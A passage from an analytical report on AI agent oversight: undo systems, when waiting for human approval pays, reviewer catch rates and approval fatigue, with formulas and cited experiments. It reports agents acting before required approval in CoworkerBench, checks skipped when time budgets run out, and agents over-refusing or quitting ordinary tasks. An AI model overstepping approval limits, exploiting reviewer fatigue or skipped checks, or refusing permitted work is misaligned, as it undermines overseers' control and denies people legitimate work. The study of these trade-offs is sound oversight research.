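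Simpler undo tools can be faster but less thorough. In another test, Chen and colleagues let an agent make a mistake, undid it and checked whether the task could continue. The whole process took a median of 179 milliseconds with Cordon and about 100 with Git's usual restore command. But the Git command left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any of the 15 trials. The task could continue in 12 of 15 trials after a more thorough Git clean-up, and in all 15 with Cordon.

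### What Atomix's 7.7 microseconds leave out

Mohammadi and colleagues report that Atomix adds 7.7 microseconds of bookkeeping to each step in runs without errors. Over the invented team's 1,000 daily calls, that would come to less than a hundredth of a second. The figure includes recording each effect and checking whether a commit is allowed, but not waiting for that permission.

The wait can be far longer, because agents that share a resource have to commit in order. If one agent needs ten more minutes with a customer's file, a second agent's change to that file may have to wait ten minutes, even though the bookkeeping still takes only microseconds. The email test doesn't measure this delay either, because a system that held every email forever would also send none without clearance.

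When an agent hangs, a timeout frees the agents waiting for it, but the right length is difficult to choose. A long timeout leaves other agents waiting after every crash, but a short one may expire while the first agent is only slow, and Mohammadi and colleagues warn that moving on too early breaks the protection. A deployer can reduce the delay by dividing the work so that agents rarely share files or records, because agents that work on separate resources don't hold each other up.

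### Storage, and the work of building an undo

Storage use depends on how many old versions the system keeps. Yan's system keeps one copy of the 250 MB folder at a time and deletes it after each successful command. If the invented team kept a full copy for each of its 360 daily changes, it would need 90 GB a day. Copy-on-write needs space only for the data that changed, but systems that copy whole files can still use a lot of space if the agent keeps editing large ones. YoloFS also keeps versions the agent has abandoned, so that a user can review them or the agent can return to them.

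Saving running programs uses memory too. Dong and colleagues found that DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves if it never deleted any. Memory use stayed roughly level once DeltaBox deleted states that the agent could no longer return to and stopped saving after steps that only read data. The invented team's agent makes 600 read-only calls a day, and none of them needs a snapshot.

The published timings give a rough idea of the delay for the other 360 local calls. They come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

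| Method | Time per save | Time for 360 saves |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a 250 MB folder (Yan) | 1.82 s | 10.9 minutes |
| Snapshot of a virtual machine with E2B (Dong and colleagues) | 1.07 s | 6.4 minutes |
| Copy-on-write with DeltaBox (Dong and colleagues) | 0.011 s | 3.9 seconds, hidden if the model is busy |

Even the slowest method would delay the agent by only about 11 minutes a day. Approving each of the 360 changes in advance, at the placeholder rate of one minute each, would take six hours of staff time. Staging takes far less time, provided that reviewing the combined changes at the end is much faster than approving them one by one.

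Building the system may cost more than running it. Cordon has about 14,400 lines of code, and YoloFS has almost 11,000. A deployer could reuse an existing system but would still have to connect it to the agent. Connecting DeltaBox took about 500 lines for one coding agent and 2,200 for Codex.

Actions that affect the outside world need further work for each tool. Mohammadi and colleagues supply undo routines for files, browsers and a few other common settings, but whoever adds a new tool must write the rest. Guo and colleagues have written the necessary rules only for SQL databases. Developers may find little to reuse from other research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo effects in the outside world.

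Suppose the invented team needs two eight-hour days to add an outbox or a tested compensating action to each of its three tools that act on outside systems. At $90 an hour, the work costs $4,320, or about $17 a day over 250 working days. The team would have to repeat some of the work whenever a booking site changed its cancellation process.

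## Pricing the opportunities lost by waiting or holding back

An outbox can hold an email until someone releases it, but by then there may be no reason to send it. Suppose an agent finds a discounted block of hotel rooms and asks for approval, and the offer expires before anyone answers. That loss is irreversible, so waiting is not automatically the safe choice. Waiting can also do direct damage, as when a security fix is delayed, yet a policy based only on how hard actions are to undo will delay even replacing a leaked password.

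### A rule for when to wait for review

Whether to wait for a reviewer depends on seven quantities, valued here for one kind of time-limited booking. Of the team's 40 outward calls, 5% are unwanted, but these bookings are assumed to go wrong only 2% of the time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the action if it is right and happens at once | $200 |
| H | Harm if it is wrong | $5,000 |
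| p | Probability that it is wrong | 0.02 |
| λ (lambda) | Rate at which its value decays | 0.347 per hour, so the value halves every two hours |
| d | Time until a reviewer answers | To be found |
| k | Cost of the reviewer's attention | $1 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops | 0.8 or 0.136 |

If the agent acts at once, the expected value is (1 − p)V − pH. If it waits, a right action is worth only V·e^(−λd) when it finally happens. The reviewer stops a share c of the wrong actions, which leaves an expected harm of p(1 − c)H, and the review costs k. Subtracting one expected value from the other shows that waiting pays when

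**p·c·H > (1 − p)·V·(1 − e^(−λd)) + k**

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the delay loss plus the attention cost. Machine overhead is small enough to leave out.

If the reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions, review prevents an expected $80 of harm, or $79 after paying for the reviewer's attention. Acting correctly has an expected value of $196 (98% of $200), so review is worthwhile until the delay has cost about 40% of that value, which takes about 1.5 hours. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong actions, as in one test of confirmation requests, review prevents an expected $13.60 of harm, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 11 minutes.

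The general formula for the longest worthwhile wait is

**d = −(1/λ) · ln(1 − (p·c·H − k) / ((1 − p)·V))**

If the fraction inside the logarithm reaches 1, review is better than acting without it, however long the review takes. At the 80% catch rate, this happens once the harm exceeds about $12,300. But a long enough wait can leave so little value that the agent should drop the action.

The rule assumes that reviewers never refuse a right action. Suppose they wrongly refuse 5% of them.

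| Catch rate | Longest worthwhile wait, no false blocks | Longest worthwhile wait, 5% false block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 13.6% | 11.5 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

The fewer bad actions a reviewer catches, the fewer good ones it can wrongly block before review does more harm than good. At the 13.6% catch rate, a false block rate above about 6.4% makes review a net loss, even if the answer is instant.

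The rule also assumes that stopping a wrong action adds no further cost. That assumption matters less here because the reviewer stops so few requests. If arranging a replacement takes 20 minutes of staff time ($30), the expected cost is only 48 cents per request.

A third assumption is that p stays the same during the wait, but it may shift if a price or a calendar changes. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, cites an earlier test in which agents failed to account for the age of their information even when they had timestamps. This is a reason to have ordinary software recheck prices and availability when an approval arrives, instead of relying on the agent to notice changes.

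### What deadlines do to agents

*System1-Arena* (2026) points out that most benchmarks pause the environment while the model decides, so they can't measure losses from delay. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets time pass while the agent decides how to use a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

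GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. At its minimal setting it completed 5.2% of them. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model spent generating text, its score on these tasks at the highest setting rose to 34.4%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. But the model and the tasks were the same in both tests, so the difference is good evidence of how much delay alone can reduce performance.

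In a simulation of high-frequency trading, *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that daily returns rose as the model became moderately faster, then fell when further increases in speed reduced accuracy too much.

Average delays can understate the loss if the most valuable decisions take the longest. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory decisions to accept or reject a sample. The system rejected the sample if the answer came after the deadline. With a 2.1-second deadline, the late answers from the model's thinking mode would have been worth about 0.25 more than a rejection, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. The answers that arrived in time were worth only about 0.05 more than a rejection.

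Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer therefore predicted about twice the benefit that thinking delivered. If every answer is usable, the size of this error is

**t · (1 − t) · (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)**

where t is the share that arrive on time. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which half the answers are on time, with an average gain of 0.05, and half are late, with an average gain of 0.35. The simple calculation predicts a benefit of 0.1, but the system receives only 0.025.

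A deployer could make the same mistake with human reviewers. If reviewers approve trivial requests in seconds and put off the complicated, valuable ones, the average response time will understate how long the valuable ones wait. Total output can also mislead. When Barazandeh and colleagues sent a smaller model 56 simultaneous requests instead of 8, the server produced three times as much text per second, but the share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

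Letting an agent think for longer might also reduce the need for review. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting for nine models in simulated workdays, with other agents playing the colleagues. The higher setting cut failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to hold back from something forbidden by only 10%.

In one task, the agent had to get a sales manager's written agreement before offering an advertiser a replacement broadcast slot. The strongest agent made the offer too early in two of its three runs, and in one of them then tried to withdraw the offer. Every model turn took 30 simulated seconds however much the model reasoned, so longer reasoning used no extra working time. Outside the simulation, longer reasoning would cause delay and, on these results, do little to improve restraint.

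### Incident response with and without approval

Delay is especially harmful during a computer outage or an attack. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a 2026 account of an agent system for running large networks, reports that automatic repairs were about a hundred times faster than the human-driven process. The comparison covers only well-understood faults, and the human process included more than waiting for approval. The system repaired a type of fault automatically only after the repair procedure had built up a record of success. For such faults p is low and λ is high, so the delay rule also favours acting without approval.

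Agents can save time even when people stay in charge. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers find the causes of infrastructure failures. Among groups that had adopted it, the time from detecting a problem to containing it was about 52% shorter in incidents where engineers used the agent. The comparison was observational, so differences in staffing or the kinds of incident may explain some of the gap.

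*Agentic AI for Autonomous Defense in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) reports on a system that protected the automated pipelines that build and release software. The system carried out more than 90% of its fixes without approval and left the rest, which could have seriously disrupted operations, for a person to confirm.

None of these studies ran the same agent on the same incidents with and without an approval step. They show that fast responses are possible, but a deployer can't tell from them how much of the time saved came from removing approval.

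### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its engineers, not an AI agent, caused this outage, but the case shows how the urgency of one action can lead people to rush another that isn't urgent.

Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The protection required a larger memory buffer, which engineers began introducing gradually. When they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, they switched the tool off through a system that had no gradual option and sent the change to every server within seconds.

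The change went out at 08:47 and triggered an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The setting was easy to restore, but nobody could recover the visits that had failed in the meantime.

The two changes differ clearly under the delay rule. Attackers could exploit the vulnerability, so the larger buffer was losing value every hour. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so releasing its change slowly would have done almost no harm, and even a small chance of catching a serious fault would have justified the wait. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, acknowledges that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

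Security precautions also slowed the repair. According to the plan, access controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, both in this outage and in a longer one on 18 November. Cloudflare decided to improve its "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra access in an emergency.

Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that by default releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that staged configuration releases make little sense for smaller companies, because building and using them slows product development. An outage at a small company usually affects far fewer people, so H is lower and the same delay is harder to justify.

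### How a time budget can disable a check

A deployer can cap delay by giving checks a fixed time budget. But if a check becomes slower, the cap may stop it from running at all.

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) had agents work through 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier alerts in different words. The agents could see only their last four exchanges, so they forgot some of what they had already done. Before each investigation, a guard program checked a memory store to see whether the agent had already handled the same alert. The guard had 100 milliseconds for each turn of six alerts. When too little time remained for another lookup, the agent investigated without the check.

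Khan and Lipizzi changed only the speed of the lookups. The table shows the results for two small GPT-5 models, averaged over five sets of alerts.

| Delay added to each lookup | Lookups that fitted the budget | Repeated investigations, out of 12 possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

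The guard made no mistakes when it ran, and all the damage came from checks that no longer fit within the time budget. Raising the budget to 500 milliseconds helped but still left an average of 1.6 repeats at the slowest speed.

Checking less often worked nearly as well as the fast guard. When the system loaded the stored history with a single lookup at the start of each turn, the agents repeated an average of only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations. This method misses duplicates that appear within the same turn. Khan developed the fast memory store used in the tests, so the comparison calls for some caution, though this result favours the slower stores' usual method.

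Here an unchecked action only wasted effort. If the guard had been checking payments, continuing without it could have done much more harm. A deployer who sets a time budget should log every skipped check and decide in advance whether the agent may continue without a check.

### What agents lose by holding back altogether

An agent that never takes an action loses all of the action's value, not just the part that decays during a wait. Before language-model agents were common, researchers studied this trade-off in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying to earn rewards.

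One early approach penalised agents for making earlier states impossible to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that a simple version ignores the size of the damage, so breaking a hundred vases could bring the same penalty as breaking one. The paper's alternative compares how easily the agent can reach many states with how easily it could have reached them if it had done nothing.

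A later method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several side goals. For each one, it measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal, compared with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the calculation, which amounts to

**adjusted reward = task reward − w · (total change in ability / scale)**

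The weight w sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale makes the penalty comparable between situations. The penalty applies to changes in either direction, so the agent is also penalized for gaining new abilities. The agent may cause damage if w is low and do nothing if it is high. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) reported that the method avoided many side effects with modest overhead in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life.

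Overman and Bayati adapted the idea for language models and tested it on a text adventure game. They defined "safe" as causing few ethical violations, such as stealing or deceiving, so the result concerns caution in general rather than reversibility. An unconstrained agent earned an average reward of 54.0 with a violation rate of 21.5%. A moderate setting cut that rate to 12.7% and earned 55.5, so there was no measurable loss of reward. Always taking the safest choice eliminated the remaining avoidable violations but lowered the reward by about a third, to 35.0. Each setting had only ten runs and the rewards varied a lot, so small differences between settings mean little.

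*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested reversibility directly. Before an agent changes anything, the software searches a hand-written set of rules for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. It scores each sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8. The test covered six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service.

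The refusals improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. The largest loss was in retail, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

One possible explanation, based on the delay rule, is that stronger agents make fewer mistakes, so blocking them stops more useful work for each error avoided. Kang and colleagues caution that their data can't establish this, because part of the pattern arises automatically from comparing each model's gain with its own starting score. The task score also doesn't measure harm directly, so a policy could lower it and still be worth having.

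Losses were much smaller when agents could decide when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Across 12 models, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, while GPT-4o quit 58% and its helpfulness fell by 0.31.

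Much of this favourable result comes from the tasks used. All 144 had instructions that left out something important, and the simulator made failures more likely. An agent that quits such a task often loses very little. In ordinary work, where most requests are clear, quitting 72% of tasks would make an agent nearly useless.

A second rule shows when quitting pays. If quitting earns nothing and loses nothing, it beats acting unreviewed when

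**p > V / (V + H)**

For the example booking, the threshold error probability is $200 / $5,200, or about 3.8%. The actual probability is 2%, so acting at once gains an average of $96, which an agent that refuses gives up. If a vague instruction raised the probability to 10%, acting would lose an average of $320, and stopping to ask would clearly be better.

### Estimating the decay rate from logs

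λ is usually the hardest number to find. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject actions, and what the agent does during the delay when it hands work over to a person. To estimate λ, a deployer also needs to record what the opportunity was worth when the agent asked and when the answer arrived.

If an opportunity shrinks gradually, one pair of values gives an estimate:

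**λ = ln(earlier value / later value) / time between them**

A saving that falls from $200 to $150 in 50 minutes has a decay rate λ of about 0.35 per hour, or a half-life of two hours. The deployer should average many such estimates.

If each opportunity disappears all at once, λ is easier to estimate by dividing the number that expired by the total time that all opportunities, expired or not, spent waiting. Suppose the team's booking requests wait a combined 75 hours over a month, counting each one only until someone answers it or it expires. If 26 expire, λ is 26/75, again about 0.35 per hour.

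Each kind of action needs its own estimate, because a thank-you email and a security fix lose value at very different rates when delayed. Approval logs can also bias the estimate. If reviewers answer urgent requests faster, the long waits in the log will mostly be for requests that lose little by waiting, and the estimate of λ will be too low. For bookings, the agent can avoid this bias by checking whether each offer still exists after 10, 30 and 60 minutes, even if the team has already accepted or refused it. These checks only read data, so they need no approval.

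When work has a fixed deadline and its value doesn't decay steadily, the deployer should replace 1 − e^(−λd) in the delay rule with the share of answers that arrive too late. If late answers tend to concern more valuable actions, weighting each answer by the value of the action it concerns avoids the error that Barazandeh and colleagues measured.

### Setting a time limit in advance

Even a good estimate of λ doesn't help if no reviewer is available. A deployer can decide beforehand whether an agent that gets no answer in time should go ahead, drop the action or take a reversible substitute, such as a booking with free cancellation.

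The best default depends on how much value is left. An unreviewed booking has an expected harm of $100, and its expected benefit starts at $196 and halves every two hours, so the benefit exceeds the harm for just under two hours. If the time limit is shorter than that, going ahead is better than dropping the booking. If it is longer, the agent should drop the booking or find a substitute.

Time limits help most when reviewers either answer quickly or don't answer for hours. If nearly all replies come within ten minutes, a request that has waited 20 minutes will probably keep waiting, and the team gains little by holding it longer. If replies arrive at a steady rate throughout the day, there is no such point at which to give up.

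Going ahead by default is risky when many requests arrive together. The queue grows, more requests reach the time limit and run without review, and reviewers catch none of the errors in them. The team should therefore allow this default only for kinds of action with a known error rate and a limited maximum harm, and cap how many can run unreviewed in a day. For actions like replacing a leaked password, the team can authorise the agent to act immediately and tell a person afterwards.

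## Measuring what confirmation requests cost and what they catch

In the booking example, it is worth waiting about 89 minutes for a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong actions, but only about 11 minutes for one who stops 13.6%. A deployer who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell how long an agent should wait, or whether it should ask at all. Few deployers seem to have the records to calculate that rate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as the agent works. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

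Someone spends seconds reading a confirmation request and then needs more time to get back to their own work, and the agent may sit idle until they answer. The benefit to the deployer depends on the catch rate.

### Logging requests and planting false ones

The software around the agent can record when each request appeared, when a person opened it, when they answered and what they decided. The time from opening to answering is a rough measure of reading time, and is too high if the person looked away. The time from appearing to answering is the delay *d* in the rule for when to wait. The log of tool calls shows how much of that delay the agent spent idle.

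Interruption is harder to measure. One approximation is the time between a person's answer to a request and their next action in their own work. A team could also compare how much people finish on days with many requests and days with few.

A team can't calculate the catch rate from the log alone, because a wrong action that a reviewer approves looks like an ordinary approval unless someone notices the mistake. If the team counts only the mistakes it later discovers, it will overestimate the share its reviewers catch.

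*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests testing reviewers directly. The system occasionally shows them a proposed action that is wrong but harmless, and intercepts it before it takes effect. The share of these actions that reviewers refuse is an estimate of the catch rate. If an agent's approval log shows that reviewers accept actions reflexively, the paper would no longer classify it as an agent whose every important action a person approves, regardless of what its settings require.

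The invented team could plant one false request a day among its 40 real ones, which would take about a minute of staff time. Suppose reviewers have refused 16 of the 20 false requests after 20 working days. The estimated catch rate is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. This interval is too wide to detect a small improvement, but easily narrow enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most mistakes from one who catches one in seven.

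The planted requests should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still miss a confidential attachment. They should also be rare. One a day raises the share of unwanted requests from 5% to about 7%, but ten a day would raise it to 24%, and reviewers who see that many errors will probably read more carefully than usual.

### How long people take to answer

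Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. Another 20, who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, took 38.6 seconds.

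People can decide more quickly on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to decide on all 18 of the agent's actions spent an average of 142.1 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

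At these speeds, reading 40 requests would take the team 5 to 26 minutes a day and cost $8 to $39. The placeholder of one minute per request therefore leaves about 20 to 50 seconds for switching from other work and back. Neither experiment can confirm this switching time, because the participants had no other work to return to.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that supervising agents takes considerable effort. It covered ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files and dealing with uncertainty about whether output was correct. Half of the developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of these activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. An estimate based only on reading time would leave out much of this effort.

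Logs of real work give an upper limit on how often agents wait for approval. SyFI TraceLab is a public collection of records from 52 users of Claude Code and Codex, with almost 744,000 tool calls. It doesn't record approvals, but for about 338,000 Codex calls it compares the total time with the time the command took to run. The difference includes any wait for approval, along with delays in starting the command.

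The median gap was 0.16 seconds and the mean was 1.38 seconds. One call in 100 had a gap longer than 10.2 seconds, so at most 1% of calls can have waited longer than that for a person. Some of these users may have switched approvals off, and most calls probably didn't need approval, so the figures don't show how long a person took to respond when the agent did ask.

Replies to messages give a better idea of how long an agent might wait. According to SyFI TraceLab, the median time before a user's next message was about 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasted longer than about 15 minutes. Waits of more than an hour accounted for roughly 90% of idle time. These users were mostly replying to finished work and might answer an approval request sooner, but not if they were at lunch or asleep.

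If the booking requests had the same waits, an offer would lose only about $1.60 of its value at the median delay. A 15-minute delay would lose about $16, more than the $13.60 of expected harm that a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate prevents. The average wait of nearly 40 minutes represents neither case well, so a deployer should look at the whole distribution, especially the share of requests that exceed the longest worthwhile wait.

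### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex.

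The rate alone can't show this. The share of requests that people refuse depends on three things:

**share refused = b · c + (1 − b) · f**

Here *b* is the base rate of unwanted actions among the requests, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the false block rate. Suppose people refuse 3% of requests and never refuse a harmless one.

| Unwanted actions among the requests | Catch rate that would produce 3% refusals |
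|---|---|
| 3% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 22% | 13.6% |

A reviewer who catches every unwanted request and one who catches very few could therefore both approve 97% of requests. If fewer than 3% of requests are unwanted, even the first reviewer must be refusing some harmless ones.

OpenAI's data suggest that the base rate can be very low. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's own coding agents. Of these, 720 went beyond the agents' restricted environment and would have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. If it judged them correctly, careful people reviewing the same requests would have approved 99%. The reviewer missed about 10% of the overreaching actions in a separate test, but misses at that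 rate wouldn't change the estimate much.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject. The difference shows that users will say no when they have a reason to, but not that they read plans more carefully than prompts. A plan covers a whole approach, so a user may reject a safe one because they would rather do the work another way. If 39% of plans and 3% of prompts deserved rejection, users who read both equally carefully would reject them at these rates.

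Developers' own reports are better evidence of inattention. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

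Developers who knew of the risks reported less careful review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to other groups.

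Sometimes even reading the prompt closely wouldn't help, because it shows a command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 31 of their 290 incident reports.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues includes a harder case. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a file to that auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name are as expected. But the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private, and nothing in the final request shows this. People who saw only a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions in the experiment.

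### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

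The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so readers can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
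|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either the testers or the automated check could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers caught the same kinds of mistakes as the check, at least among the commands in this test.

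The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as the confirmation requests multiplied, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and testers who saw it late. If fast, careless testers got through more prompts, they would have been more likely to see the command late, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

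Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review other explanations that apply even when the reviewer isn't tired. People tend to accept an automated system's wrong suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and a confirmation request always shows the agent's choice first. This position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how much each tendency contributes.

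The setting may have made the testers less careful than people are in their ordinary work. They had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. They also knew less about the project than its owner would. But being evaluated may have made some of them more careful, and a developer at work may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. There is more uncertainty about how differently people behave in their own projects, which can't be determined from this study.

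Anthropic's data from real sessions point in the same direction, but less strongly. The company used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

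Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published these figures when it announced that the automated check would become the default for most plans. It doesn't report a false block rate for either side of the controlled study, even though a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

Other experiments have found higher catch rates, but with far more unwanted actions among the requests.

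| Experiment | Unwanted actions among the requests | Catch rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
| Ting Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

People who see a bad request every minute or so have good reason to stay alert, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation (responding less to something as it becomes familiar) may become the main risk when violations are rare. The invented team's requests are unwanted 5% of the time, closer to Anthropic's conditions than to the other two. The experiments also differ in their participants and tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the base rate.

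One average can also hide large differences between actions. In Ting Yan's study, all seven unwanted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 12% stopped the agent from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which would have done little harm, but 79% stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. A deployer who estimates the catch rate from minor mistakes may therefore underestimate how often people catch alarming ones. Estimating the rate separately for each kind of action avoids this.

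### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan explored this with a simulation based on the 125 hand-labelled coding actions described earlier. A language model scored each action for risk. Actions below a chosen score went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability depended on how many requests had already arrived:

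**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))**

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

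Turan varied the risk score at which the agent had to ask and counted the dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get past the scoring model when the agent asks for confirmation too rarely, and past a tired reviewer when it asks too often. The safest policy is somewhere in between, and a reviewer with more capacity can handle a larger share of the actions.

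The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan chose the shape of the curve without fitting it to data from real people, and says so. The 64% figure also shouldn't serve as a target, because about two thirds of the 125 actions were, by Turan's labels, dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In ordinary use, only a few per cent of requests are likely to be unwanted, so sending 64% of them for approval would waste nearly all of a reviewer's capacity.

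The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, a relative drop of about 70%, which is not far from the 80% drop in the model. But the model's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. Asking for confirmation less often can at best bring reviewers back to the catch rate they had when they were fresh, which for these testers was about one dangerous command in six.

### Evidence from security warnings and clinical alerts

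Research on approval fatigue with agents is recent, but people have been dismissing computer warnings for decades. The usual example is the warning a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity. A 2013 field study found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of these warnings, according to tianpan.co, while Wang and colleagues put the figure above 90%. Like the 97% approval rate, neither figure separates mistakes from correct decisions, because many honest sites have faulty certificates and clicking through is often right.

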